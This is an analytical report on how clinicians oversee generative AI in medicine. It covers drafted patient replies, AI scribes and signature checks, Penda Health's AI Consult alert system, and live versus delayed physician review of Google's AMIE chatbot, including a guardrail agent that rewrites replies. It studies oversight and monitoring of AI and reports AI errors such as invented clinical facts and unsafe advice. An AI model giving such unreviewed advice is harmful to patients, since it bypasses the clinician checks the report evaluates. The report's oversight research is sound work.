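Clinicians discard most of the replies that models draft for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of them from working clinics. Clinicians used 12% of drafts in one health system, 17.5% in another and 20% in a third. In the second system, the share rose to 35.8% at follow-up, after nurses had joined the group. Clinicians there sent 2.6% of drafts with minimal changes or none.

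Drafts have had mixed effects on the time clinicians spend on messages. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. In another, reading and writing times did not change, but clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. The New York University study mentioned earlier found a small time saving.

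Low use helps explain the small savings, because a clinician usually has to look at a draft before rejecting it. If reading a draft takes 15 seconds and she uses one in five, she reads for 75 seconds for each draft she uses. That draft has to save her more than 75 seconds of writing to save time overall.

Doctors may also discard a safe draft for its tone and accept a dangerous one because it reads well, so discarding a draft isn't the same as catching an error. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The questions came from invented cancer patients, so the rate is probably lower for routine messages. But even one such draft in a thousand would matter in a clinic that answers thousands of messages a month.

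### What a signature shows

A doctor can sign a note with one click, so the signature shows who accepts responsibility for the note but not how much of it the doctor read. Ontario's Auditor General wants clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed each AI-generated note before it becomes final, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). A confirmation box may remind a doctor to read the note, but the doctor can also tick it without reading.

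A hospital can learn more from how long a note was open on the screen. A 400-word note takes well over a minute to read, so a doctor who signed it after six seconds can't have read it all. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have left the note open while she took a phone call.

Edits show only that a doctor looked at part of the note. In the discharge trial, doctors edited 83% of the drafts and still missed most of the wrong abbreviations. The amount of editing can also be misleading. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

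Much of that variation may be a matter of style. Three ear, nose and throat surgeons in the study by Taylor and colleagues graded 26 notes and reported no error that posed any risk. Yet in the notes with editing data, surgeons in that specialty changed a median of 34% of the words, while family doctors, who reported more problems, changed only 8%. It would therefore be unsafe to conclude from the amount of editing that the surgeons had worse drafts or that the family doctors were careless.

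A log of opened sources is most useful when the doctor couldn't know the answer without opening them. If a reply says a patient's kidney test was normal and nobody opened the result, the doctor probably didn't verify it. But she may have seen the result an hour earlier, and opening it doesn't prove she read the right line. Doctors who know their hospital monitors this activity can also leave notes open or change a few words to look thorough.

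All these traces are more useful for finding notes that nobody read than for proving that someone read a note well. To measure how well notes are reviewed, a hospital has to compare the draft, the signed note and the recording for a sample of visits. Yesil recommends comparing drafts with final records, which would show what doctors changed. The hospital also needs the recording, because wrong statements that nobody changed are identical in the draft and the signed note, just as correct ones are.

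### The dispute over clinician review

In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) call clinician review a fragile safeguard. They argue that an AI scribe replaces writing notes with checking them, often later in the day. The doctor then has to recall the conversation, perhaps after several similar visits. Most drafts look good enough, which encourages the doctor to read the next one less carefully.

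A hospital that buys a scribe expecting faster notes makes this worse, because doctors feel pressure to check quickly even if no manager tells them to. Preston and colleagues also doubt that training or accountability can solve the problem, because neither gives a doctor more time or better information. Errors that a doctor misses pass to people who weren't at the visit. If the scribe turns "we might consider a scan" into "scan planned", a receptionist reading the note can't know what the doctor meant.

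Defenders answer that review makes the risk manageable. Ontario's minister responsible for procurement, Stephen Crawford, said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute also calls the inaccuracies manageable if there is human review and disciplined procurement. But Preston and colleagues question this reliance on review, so an assurance that doctors will review the notes doesn't answer them.

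A better defence is that doctors also make mistakes when they write notes. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care records. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The vendor had an interest in the result, and it must have applied a strict standard to flag a fifth of the physicians' notes. Even so, a hospital should count the errors in its current notes before rejecting scribes over theirs.

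Unedited AI notes can be much worse than human ones. UW Medicine (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration test in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point scale.

Patients' records contain signed notes, so the fairest comparison is between AI drafts that doctors have edited and notes they wrote without AI. In a discharge-note simulation by Song and colleagues, the edited drafts scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and the notes written without AI scored 4.20, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The six physicians did not have patients waiting, so the result is good evidence that a reviewed draft can be better than a note written without AI, but not that it will be at the end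 of a busy clinic.

### One clinic's day

Suppose a family doctor sees 20 patients and has a scribe draft every note. She also receives 30 drafted replies, 10 about symptoms, medicines or test results and the rest about matters such as appointments and forms.

A clinician might take four minutes to check a note thoroughly, two to read it and two to compare the medicines, allergies and results with the record. A reply might take a minute and a half, including reading the patient's message and looking at the record once. These times are assumptions, as are the shorter times for a graded check, in which the clinician reads the riskiest parts closely and skims the rest.

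| Drafts | Number | Thorough check of everything | Graded check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 20 | 4 minutes each, 80 in total | 1.5 minutes each, 30 in total |
| Replies about symptoms, medicines or results | 10 | 1.5 minutes each, 15 in total | 1.5 minutes each, 15 in total |
| Other replies | 20 | 1.5 minutes each, 30 in total | 15 seconds each, 5 in total |
| Whole day | 50 | 125 minutes | 50 minutes |

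Few doctors have two spare hours a day. UCLA physicians without a scribe spent just over four minutes on each note, so a four-minute check would take about as long as writing the note. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes a typical primary care workload of about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half, or 36 seconds each. At that pace, a doctor would spend 18 minutes on the 30 replies instead of the 45 that a thorough check needs.

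A clinic that requires thorough checks of everything without providing the time will therefore get quick checks instead, and it won't control which parts doctors skip. The graded check still takes 50 minutes, but a clinic could plausibly schedule that.

### What to check closely and what to skim

The reported errors suggest where the doctor should spend those minutes:

| Check closely | Example of a reported error | Source |
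|---|---|---|
| Drug names | Ibuprofen became nifedipine | Fox and colleagues |
| Doses | A paracetamol dose was half of what the doctor had said | Fox and colleagues |
| Allergies | An inaudible answer became an aspirin allergy | Fox and colleagues |
| Diagnoses | A patient without diabetes became diabetic | Taylor and colleagues |
| New symptoms | Weight loss and fatigue were missing | Taylor and colleagues |
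| Tests and follow-up | A heart tracing still to be arranged was recorded as done | Fox and colleagues |

Taylor and colleagues give seven examples of errors that physicians rated as a serious risk, and all seven fall into these categories. The doctor could skim most of the rest, such as background details and the account of a routine conversation. She should also glance at the examination section to check that any examination recorded there took place. After a telephone call, this takes a second or two.

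Skimming will let some errors through. One Davis note left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living, and the physician rated the omission three out of five for potential harm. For a frail patient who lives alone, that discussion may have been the most important part of the visit, so the doctor must be able to add items to the list of things to check for a particular patient.

Doctors may not direct their attention this way unless told to. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of a model's fabrications, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Software could help by placing the drugs, doses and allergies together at the top of the draft, next to the current list from the patient's record.

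Symptoms and follow-up plans missing from the note need a different kind of check. Right after the visit, the doctor could write down anything new the patient told her and what they agreed to do next, then look for each item in the note. This would take a few seconds per visit and depend much less on her memory at the end of the day.

A doctor who only skims a drafted reply still needs to read the patient's whole message. For example, a message about parking that ends by mentioning a tight chest needs a close check, but a sorting program might put it with the messages that don't.

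Preston and colleagues suggest another option, in which the clinician writes the most important judgements herself. A doctor could dictate the drug changes and follow-up plan in two sentences and leave the history to the scribe. If the plan is short, dictating it may take no longer than checking a draft.

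## Should the model go first, or check the clinician's work?

A doctor who dictates her own treatment plan and leaves the history to a scribe makes the most important decisions herself. A clinic can go further by reversing the usual order of work. The clinician makes every decision first and the model then reviews them, so she reads its objections instead of its drafts.

### Two orders on the same cases

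*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work among 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. For each one, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see an analysis by GPT-4 before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using sources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then gave the model the case and their answers, read its analysis and could revise what they had written. The researchers had instructed the model to compare its own answers with the doctors' and criticise both.

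| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional sources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

Doctors scored clearly higher with the model, in either order, than with conventional sources. However, the 75% for conventional sources comes from the first answers of the same 43 doctors who later revised them, so some of their gain may come from looking at the case again. The assisted doctors' scores did not differ significantly from the model's own.

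The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). That favours letting the model go first, at least on written cases where it is usually right. But the trial included no planted errors, so doctors could score well mostly by accepting good advice. In the heart-sound experiment, which did include planted errors, answering first gave no protection against them.

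The doctors' answers also influenced the model, even though it was instructed to analyse each case before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the gap is large. A reviewer that shifts towards the answer it is reviewing will miss some errors. A clinic could avoid this by sending the model the case alone, then comparing its answer with the doctor's in a separate step.

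### From a button to an automatic check

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, runs a system in which the model checks the clinician's work. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. They treat everything from newborns' fevers to high blood pressure, often without a senior colleague to ask.

The first version of Penda's AI Consult tool gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of visits over eight months in 2024, though use rose from 4% to 47% in that time. They often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Any check that clinicians have to request has this weakness, because they won't request one if they don't suspect a mistake.

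Advice on request also had a limited effect at Penda. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the model's advice. The clinicians' first notes raised safety concerns in 547 visits, and the advice helped to reduce a risk in 118. In 62% of visits, clinicians changed nothing in response. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of them, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result.

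In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with an automatic check, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes. The check runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields of the patient's record and moves on. The fields hold the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

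| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing |

For example, a clinician diagnosed a toddler with gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and the antibiotic metronidazole. The stool test had found no parasites. The model returned red because nothing in the record justified metronidazole, and the clinician removed it. She could also have acknowledged the alert and kept the prescription, since clinicians always make the final decision.

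### When to interrupt, and how often

Clinicians who see too many warnings start to ignore even the important ones, a problem called alert fatigue. Penda's staff had this problem as soon as they set the threshold for red too low. They adjusted the threshold mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of what should count as red, yellow or green.

Penda kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. The model also reasonably flagged gaps in the patient's history, but filling them all would have required Penda's clinicians to drastically change how they write notes, so Penda made the threshold for missing history more lenient. Penda also had to fix a fault in which acknowledging one red alert triggered another check on a half-written note, which often produced another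 red alert.

Early versions showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The green check mark was added to fix this.

Timing was just as important. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and telling the patient something different was awkward. Checking each field as the clinician moved on to the next solved most of the problem, provided the answer came quickly. When heavy use slowed the system in the first weeks, Penda's engineers rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average.

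Some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicines, so Penda also coached them to write during the visit.

### Fewer errors on paper

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently and the software recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 of them.

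After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues also report how many visits it took to avoid one error. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Seven of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and ten worked for Penda. OpenAI also paid for the study and recruited the physicians who rated the visits. The physicians did not know the study's purpose, which limits how much anyone's interest in the result could have influenced their ratings. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but such disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

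A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. If a clinician asks about fever but doesn't write it down, she looks careless to a rater. An alert that prompts her to record it improves her score without changing the patient's care. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. However, clinicians with the tool also prescribed wrong medicines less often, which better note-keeping alone is unlikely to explain.

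Clinicians with the tool left fewer alerts unresolved after managers stepped in. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, both within the range of chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians with the tool how their share of unresolved alerts ranked against their peers'. That share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% for clinicians without the tool. The measured benefit is therefore the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

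Clinicians with the tool also began to set off fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians may also have learned what to write in a note to avoid an alert, which is useful but isn't quite the same as giving better care.

### No measurable change for patients

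Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients get better when clinicians use AI Consult. They ran a trial at 16 Penda facilities from April to July 2025, randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolling 9,691 patients. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

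The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favours the AI group instead. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A halving of failures is unlikely, but a modest benefit is possible.

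The written decisions did improve again. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the clinician had the tool.

Both results can be true because most rated errors evidently do no harm that shows up within two weeks. Raters in the earlier study found a treatment error in more than half of visits, but only about 20 in 1,000 patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if treatment errors caused all 20 failures, 13% fewer errors would prevent only two or three of them, lowering the failure rate from 2% to 1.74%.

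It takes a very large trial to detect such a small change. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total is twice *n*, multiplied by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial's planners also used 1.5.

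| Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About 7,000 |
| 2% | 1.5% | About 32,000 |
| 2% | 1.74% | About 128,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial around the first row of the table and aimed to enrol 9,000 patients, partly to allow for dropouts. They also cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. In the trial, only 31 patients died or went into hospital.

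Besides sample size, another reason is that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The toddler with gastroenteritis would probably have recovered with or without metronidazole. Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. In another visit, the model flagged anaemia in a two-year-old whose clinician had recorded only tonsillitis, and treating an iron deficiency takes months.

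Good care can look worse by some measures. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be more satisfied when they get one. If a clinician follows an alert and withholds the antibiotic, the patient may be more likely to come back and count as a treatment failure.

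During the trial, Penda added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas most of the improvement a few months earlier had coincided with coaching and rankings. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have already learned from the button version, which had been available at every clinic in 2024.

### Ignored alerts and shared errors

When the clinician goes first and the model checks her work, she has to think the case through before she sees the model's opinion. The model also interrupts her according to how serious the problem seems, so she doesn't have to read a full draft for every patient. If the model misses something, the patient usually gets the care he would have had without it, whereas a mistake in a plan written by the model reaches the patient if the clinician overlooks it.

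When the clinician goes first and the model checks her work, she still has to make the decision and write it down. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, although the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Having the clinician go first therefore suits diagnosis and prescribing, which she would do anyway, better than tasks such as note-writing, where the model is meant to save her time.

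An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the trial, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians had fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel rated the advice in 918 as safe and appropriate, so clinicians ignored at least 150 alerts with good advice, even if they also ignored all 82 of the others.

Early in the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model returned several red alerts recommending oxygen. Red alerts didn't always appear on the screen at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these.

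Making alerts harder to ignore would also create a risk, because some of them are wrong. The panel judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate. One clinician complained that the model returned red for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. A clinic that ranks its staff by unresolved alerts gives them a reason to follow the wrong alerts too. It would be safer to let a clinician close an alert by giving a reason, and to have a senior colleague read a sample of the reasons.

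No alert appears when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. In the 2025 study, the model failed to suggest a safer alternative when a clinician prescribed a drug unsafe in early pregnancy. It also can't account for a symptom the clinician never asked about or wrote down, because it reads only her notes.

Such cases seem to be common. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. A green result makes an error less likely but doesn't rule one out. A clinic can find the remaining errors only by having someone review a sample of the green visits, ideally without seeing the model's verdict first.

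## How can a physician oversee an AI that talks to patients?

Penda's clinicians talk to their patients themselves, and the model reads only what they write down. When an AI interviews the patient, no clinician takes part unless the clinic arranges it, and the patient may act on a mistaken reply immediately. Google researchers have tested two ways to oversee such a system, both using a chatbot called the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). In one, a physician watches every conversation live. In the other, the AI only collects information, and a physician later decides what to tell the patient.

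### A physician watching every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested live supervision at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *The Lancet* has since published the study, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted by text with AMIE, the diagnostic AI, up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers for them to correct, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

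Seven internal medicine physicians supervised the chats, with one assigned to each. The patient shared his screen on a video call, and the supervisor watched with her camera and microphone off. She had to stop the chat if she was immediately concerned that the patient might harm himself or someone else, if the AI was causing him significant distress, if she saw a potential for clinical harm, or if he asked to stop. Right after the chat, she spoke to him on the same call to answer his concerns and correct anything AMIE had got wrong.

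No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors stepped in three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. However, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

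Two patients never had their appointment. For the other 98, three physicians read the medical records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. The patient's doctor could have read AMIE's list before making that judgement, which may have raised the agreement somewhat.

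### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

If the true share of chats that need stopping is *r*, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 37% when *r* is 1%, so a study of this size would often miss a problem that common. It falls to about 5% when *r* is 3%. Seeing none in 100 is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 3%, but a clinic with 1,000 chats a month could still have 30 that needed stopping. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

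Even the 3% limit holds only if all 100 chats tested the same system. After 50 chats, the team switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long. For each model, 50 chats without a stop can rule out only stop rates above about 6%.

Counting stops is also a narrow measure of safety. The supervisor could leave an error for the debrief if it didn't seem dangerous enough to interrupt the chat, and nobody counted the errors she overlooked. The study planted no errors, so it doesn't show what share of them a live supervisor would catch.

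The patients were a selected group too. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care. The study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, did not have English as their primary language, or had only a mobile phone to chat on. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

Despite this screening, one pregnancy-related and one mental health problem came up during the chats, because the patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on record. A clinic that screens patients by their recorded complaint should expect some of them to raise problems it meant to exclude.

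Patients also knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online, and such challenges can make a model's answers less safe. Because no patient turned out to need emergency care, the study couldn't test whether AMIE would send patients there when necessary.

### Why live supervision doesn't save physician time

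The supervisor watched the whole chat and then held the debrief, and the patient still saw another clinician. Supervisors also had to help some patients log in and share their screens. Older patients often had long chats because they typed slowly or took many medicines. Brodeur and colleagues say the arrangement is resource intensive but think it can serve as a gold standard for safety.

A good history might shorten the appointment, but the Boston study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show this. Doctors reported on 60 of the appointments. They had no chance to read AMIE's output before 16 of these, and they found it helpful in 75% of the other 44.

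*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, describes a randomised trial in China in which specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had first used a history-taking chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes with patients who had not. The patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. If a physician had watched each chat, the total physician time per patient would have been about 6.6 minutes, roughly 50% more than without the chatbot.

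A clinic could save time by having physicians watch only the doubtful chats, but it would need a way to identify them. In the Boston study, neither AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses nor their entropy was associated with accuracy, so both would have been a poor basis for choosing which chats to supervise.

### An AI that takes the history but gives no advice

The second design separates the conversation from the medical advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called guardrailed-AMIE, or g-AMIE. It may ask a patient any relevant question without a physician reviewing it first, but it may not offer a diagnosis or recommend tests, medicines, referrals or lifestyle changes for that particular patient. A physician approves all such advice before the patient receives it.

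The system divides the work among three agents, which are programs that use a language model for one part of the task.

The dialogue agent first takes a general history from the patient, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. For example, if the list includes a strained muscle and a clot in the leg, it might ask about recent long journeys. It then summarises the history, asks the patient to confirm it and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

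The guardrail agent checks every reply before it goes to the patient. If it finds individual medical advice, it tries up to three times to rewrite the reply. The check is useful because worried patients often press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. When one patient asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

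The line between a question and advice isn't always clear. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, and their agreement was only 80%. The guardrail agent's judgements were about 96% accurate against labels from the two students who agreed most often.

When the conversation ends, the note-writing agent produces a SOAP note, the standard format many doctors learn in training. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (the next steps). The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript, then uses them to work out the assessment and plan. Finally, it drafts a message that explains the diagnosis and next steps to the patient in plain language.

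### The review screen

Vedadi and colleagues designed the physician's screen with ten outpatient physicians, all of whom wanted to see the SOAP format and the original conversation. The patient's main complaint appears at the top, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message but not the transcript.

She then either approves the message, with or without changes, or decides that the history isn't sufficient and asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

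The transcript lets the physician check the note against what the patient wrote. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and included an argument that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who read only the note would find that argument reasonable, but the pain appears in the transcript.

The transcript is less helpful when g-AMIE never asked the right question. In its trial, examiners had listed ten warning signs worth asking about in each case, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them. Human clinicians covered fewer, and even a good doctor wouldn't be expected to ask about all ten. But the reviewing physician has to notice which important questions are missing, and she can't ask them without arranging another consultation.

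### Sixty simulated consultations

The trial used 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career physician. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold individual advice and write a note and a draft message. More experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who or what had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the outcome.

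| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

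In the six consultations where g-AMIE didn't fully withhold advice, the lapses seem to have been mild. The rater never judged that it had definitely given advice. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. But only one person rated each conversation, and the medical students' disagreements suggest that another rater might have counted differently.

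Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. If a full consultation takes 15 minutes, 60 consultations would take 15 hours and reviewing 60 g-AMIE cases would take nine. The physicians asked for a follow-up in four cases, which would add an hour if each needed a full consultation. The total saving would be five hours, or a third.

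The comparison is also with typed consultations, where the physician has to wait for the patient to type, so a clinic that normally sees patients in person or by video might save less time.

### When the physicians' edits didn't help

The reviewing physicians often thought g-AMIE's work needed correcting, especially the plan, which they saw a clinically significant reason to change in half of the cases. Yet their edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases, lowered it in 13 (21.7%), and left it unchanged in 43.

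This is partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses left little room for improvement. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 49 cases, and the correct diagnosis was somewhere on its list in 55. The human clinicians' diagnoses were worse before review, and the same kind of review improved them more often.

The reviewers also shortened g-AMIE's long notes, often by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses. This could make a note quicker to read, but raters might judge it less complete. Some reviewers edited with billing or later readers in mind. Vedadi and colleagues had given the reviewers no specific training in the task.

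A case is worth reviewing for more than diagnostic quality. The physicians consistently corrected invented facts, which appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes as in notes written by humans. They also added warnings about when to seek urgent care, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. But they made g-AMIE's choice of tests worse, and independent raters judged that they had not edited 43.3% of the patient messages appropriately.

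These results suggest giving physicians more specific instructions for the review rather than dropping it. A physician could concentrate on facts that conflict with the transcript and on missing warnings or follow-up, and change a diagnosis only when she can point to evidence for the change. Nobody has tested whether such instructions would prevent the harmful edits. Vedadi and colleagues' general case for delayed review also needs testing with real patients, since people who are frightened, vague or in pain are harder to interview than actors with prepared answers.

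The study has other limits. The clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the clinicians' scores to judge how well they practise. Physicians in particular learn to discuss diagnoses while taking a history, which may be why they found it hardest to avoid doing so. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both AMIE studies.

### Live or delayed?

| | Live supervision | Delayed review |
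|---|---|---|
| What the AI may tell the patient | Possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor | No individual diagnosis or treatment advice |
| When the physician can correct it | During the chat or straight afterwards | Before the patient receives any advice |
| Physician time | The whole chat and the debrief | About 60% of a typed consultation, plus any follow-up |
| Tested with | 100 selected patients | Actors in 60 scenarios |

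Delayed review is the stronger safeguard for advice that can wait. A live supervisor reads AMIE's reply at the same time as the patient, so the supervisor can correct a wrong diagnosis but can't stop the patient from seeing it. With g-AMIE, the patient sees a diagnosis only after a physician has approved it.

Live supervision is safer in an emergency. Suppose a man types at eleven at night that he has had crushing chest pain for an hour. Under a literal reading of g-AMIE's rules, "call an ambulance" would count as individual advice, and the AI would withhold it until a physician could review the case, perhaps the next morning. A clinic would need an exception that lets the AI give emergency instructions at once, and preferably a clinician on duty whom the software can alert.

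Several reviewing physicians also complained that they could only choose between a message and a follow-up. They wanted to call the patient, order a test or arrange emergency care directly from the screen.

Some services use an arrangement between the two. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit them or take over the conversation. One doctor can presumably follow several chats this way, but a bad reply might go uncorrected for 15 minutes, and someone still has to read every reply.

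*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that people used between therapy sessions in more than 350,000 conversations. If each lasted ten minutes, one clinician would need about 32 years of full-time work to watch them all. Scult, Havlik and colleagues argue that reviewing every output fails at that scale and may even make the service less safe. They propose combining preventive design, real-time monitoring and continuous evaluation by clinicians instead. Some of these researchers work for Grow Therapy, which has an interest in showing that this approach is enough.

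Delayed review may be harder to set up for spoken conversations, because a guardrail agent has less time to check and rewrite a reply before the silence becomes awkward. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) tested a Google system that talks with patients by video, again with actors playing the patients. It concludes that the safest way to develop such systems for high-stakes diagnosis is to have the doctor, patient and AI work together.

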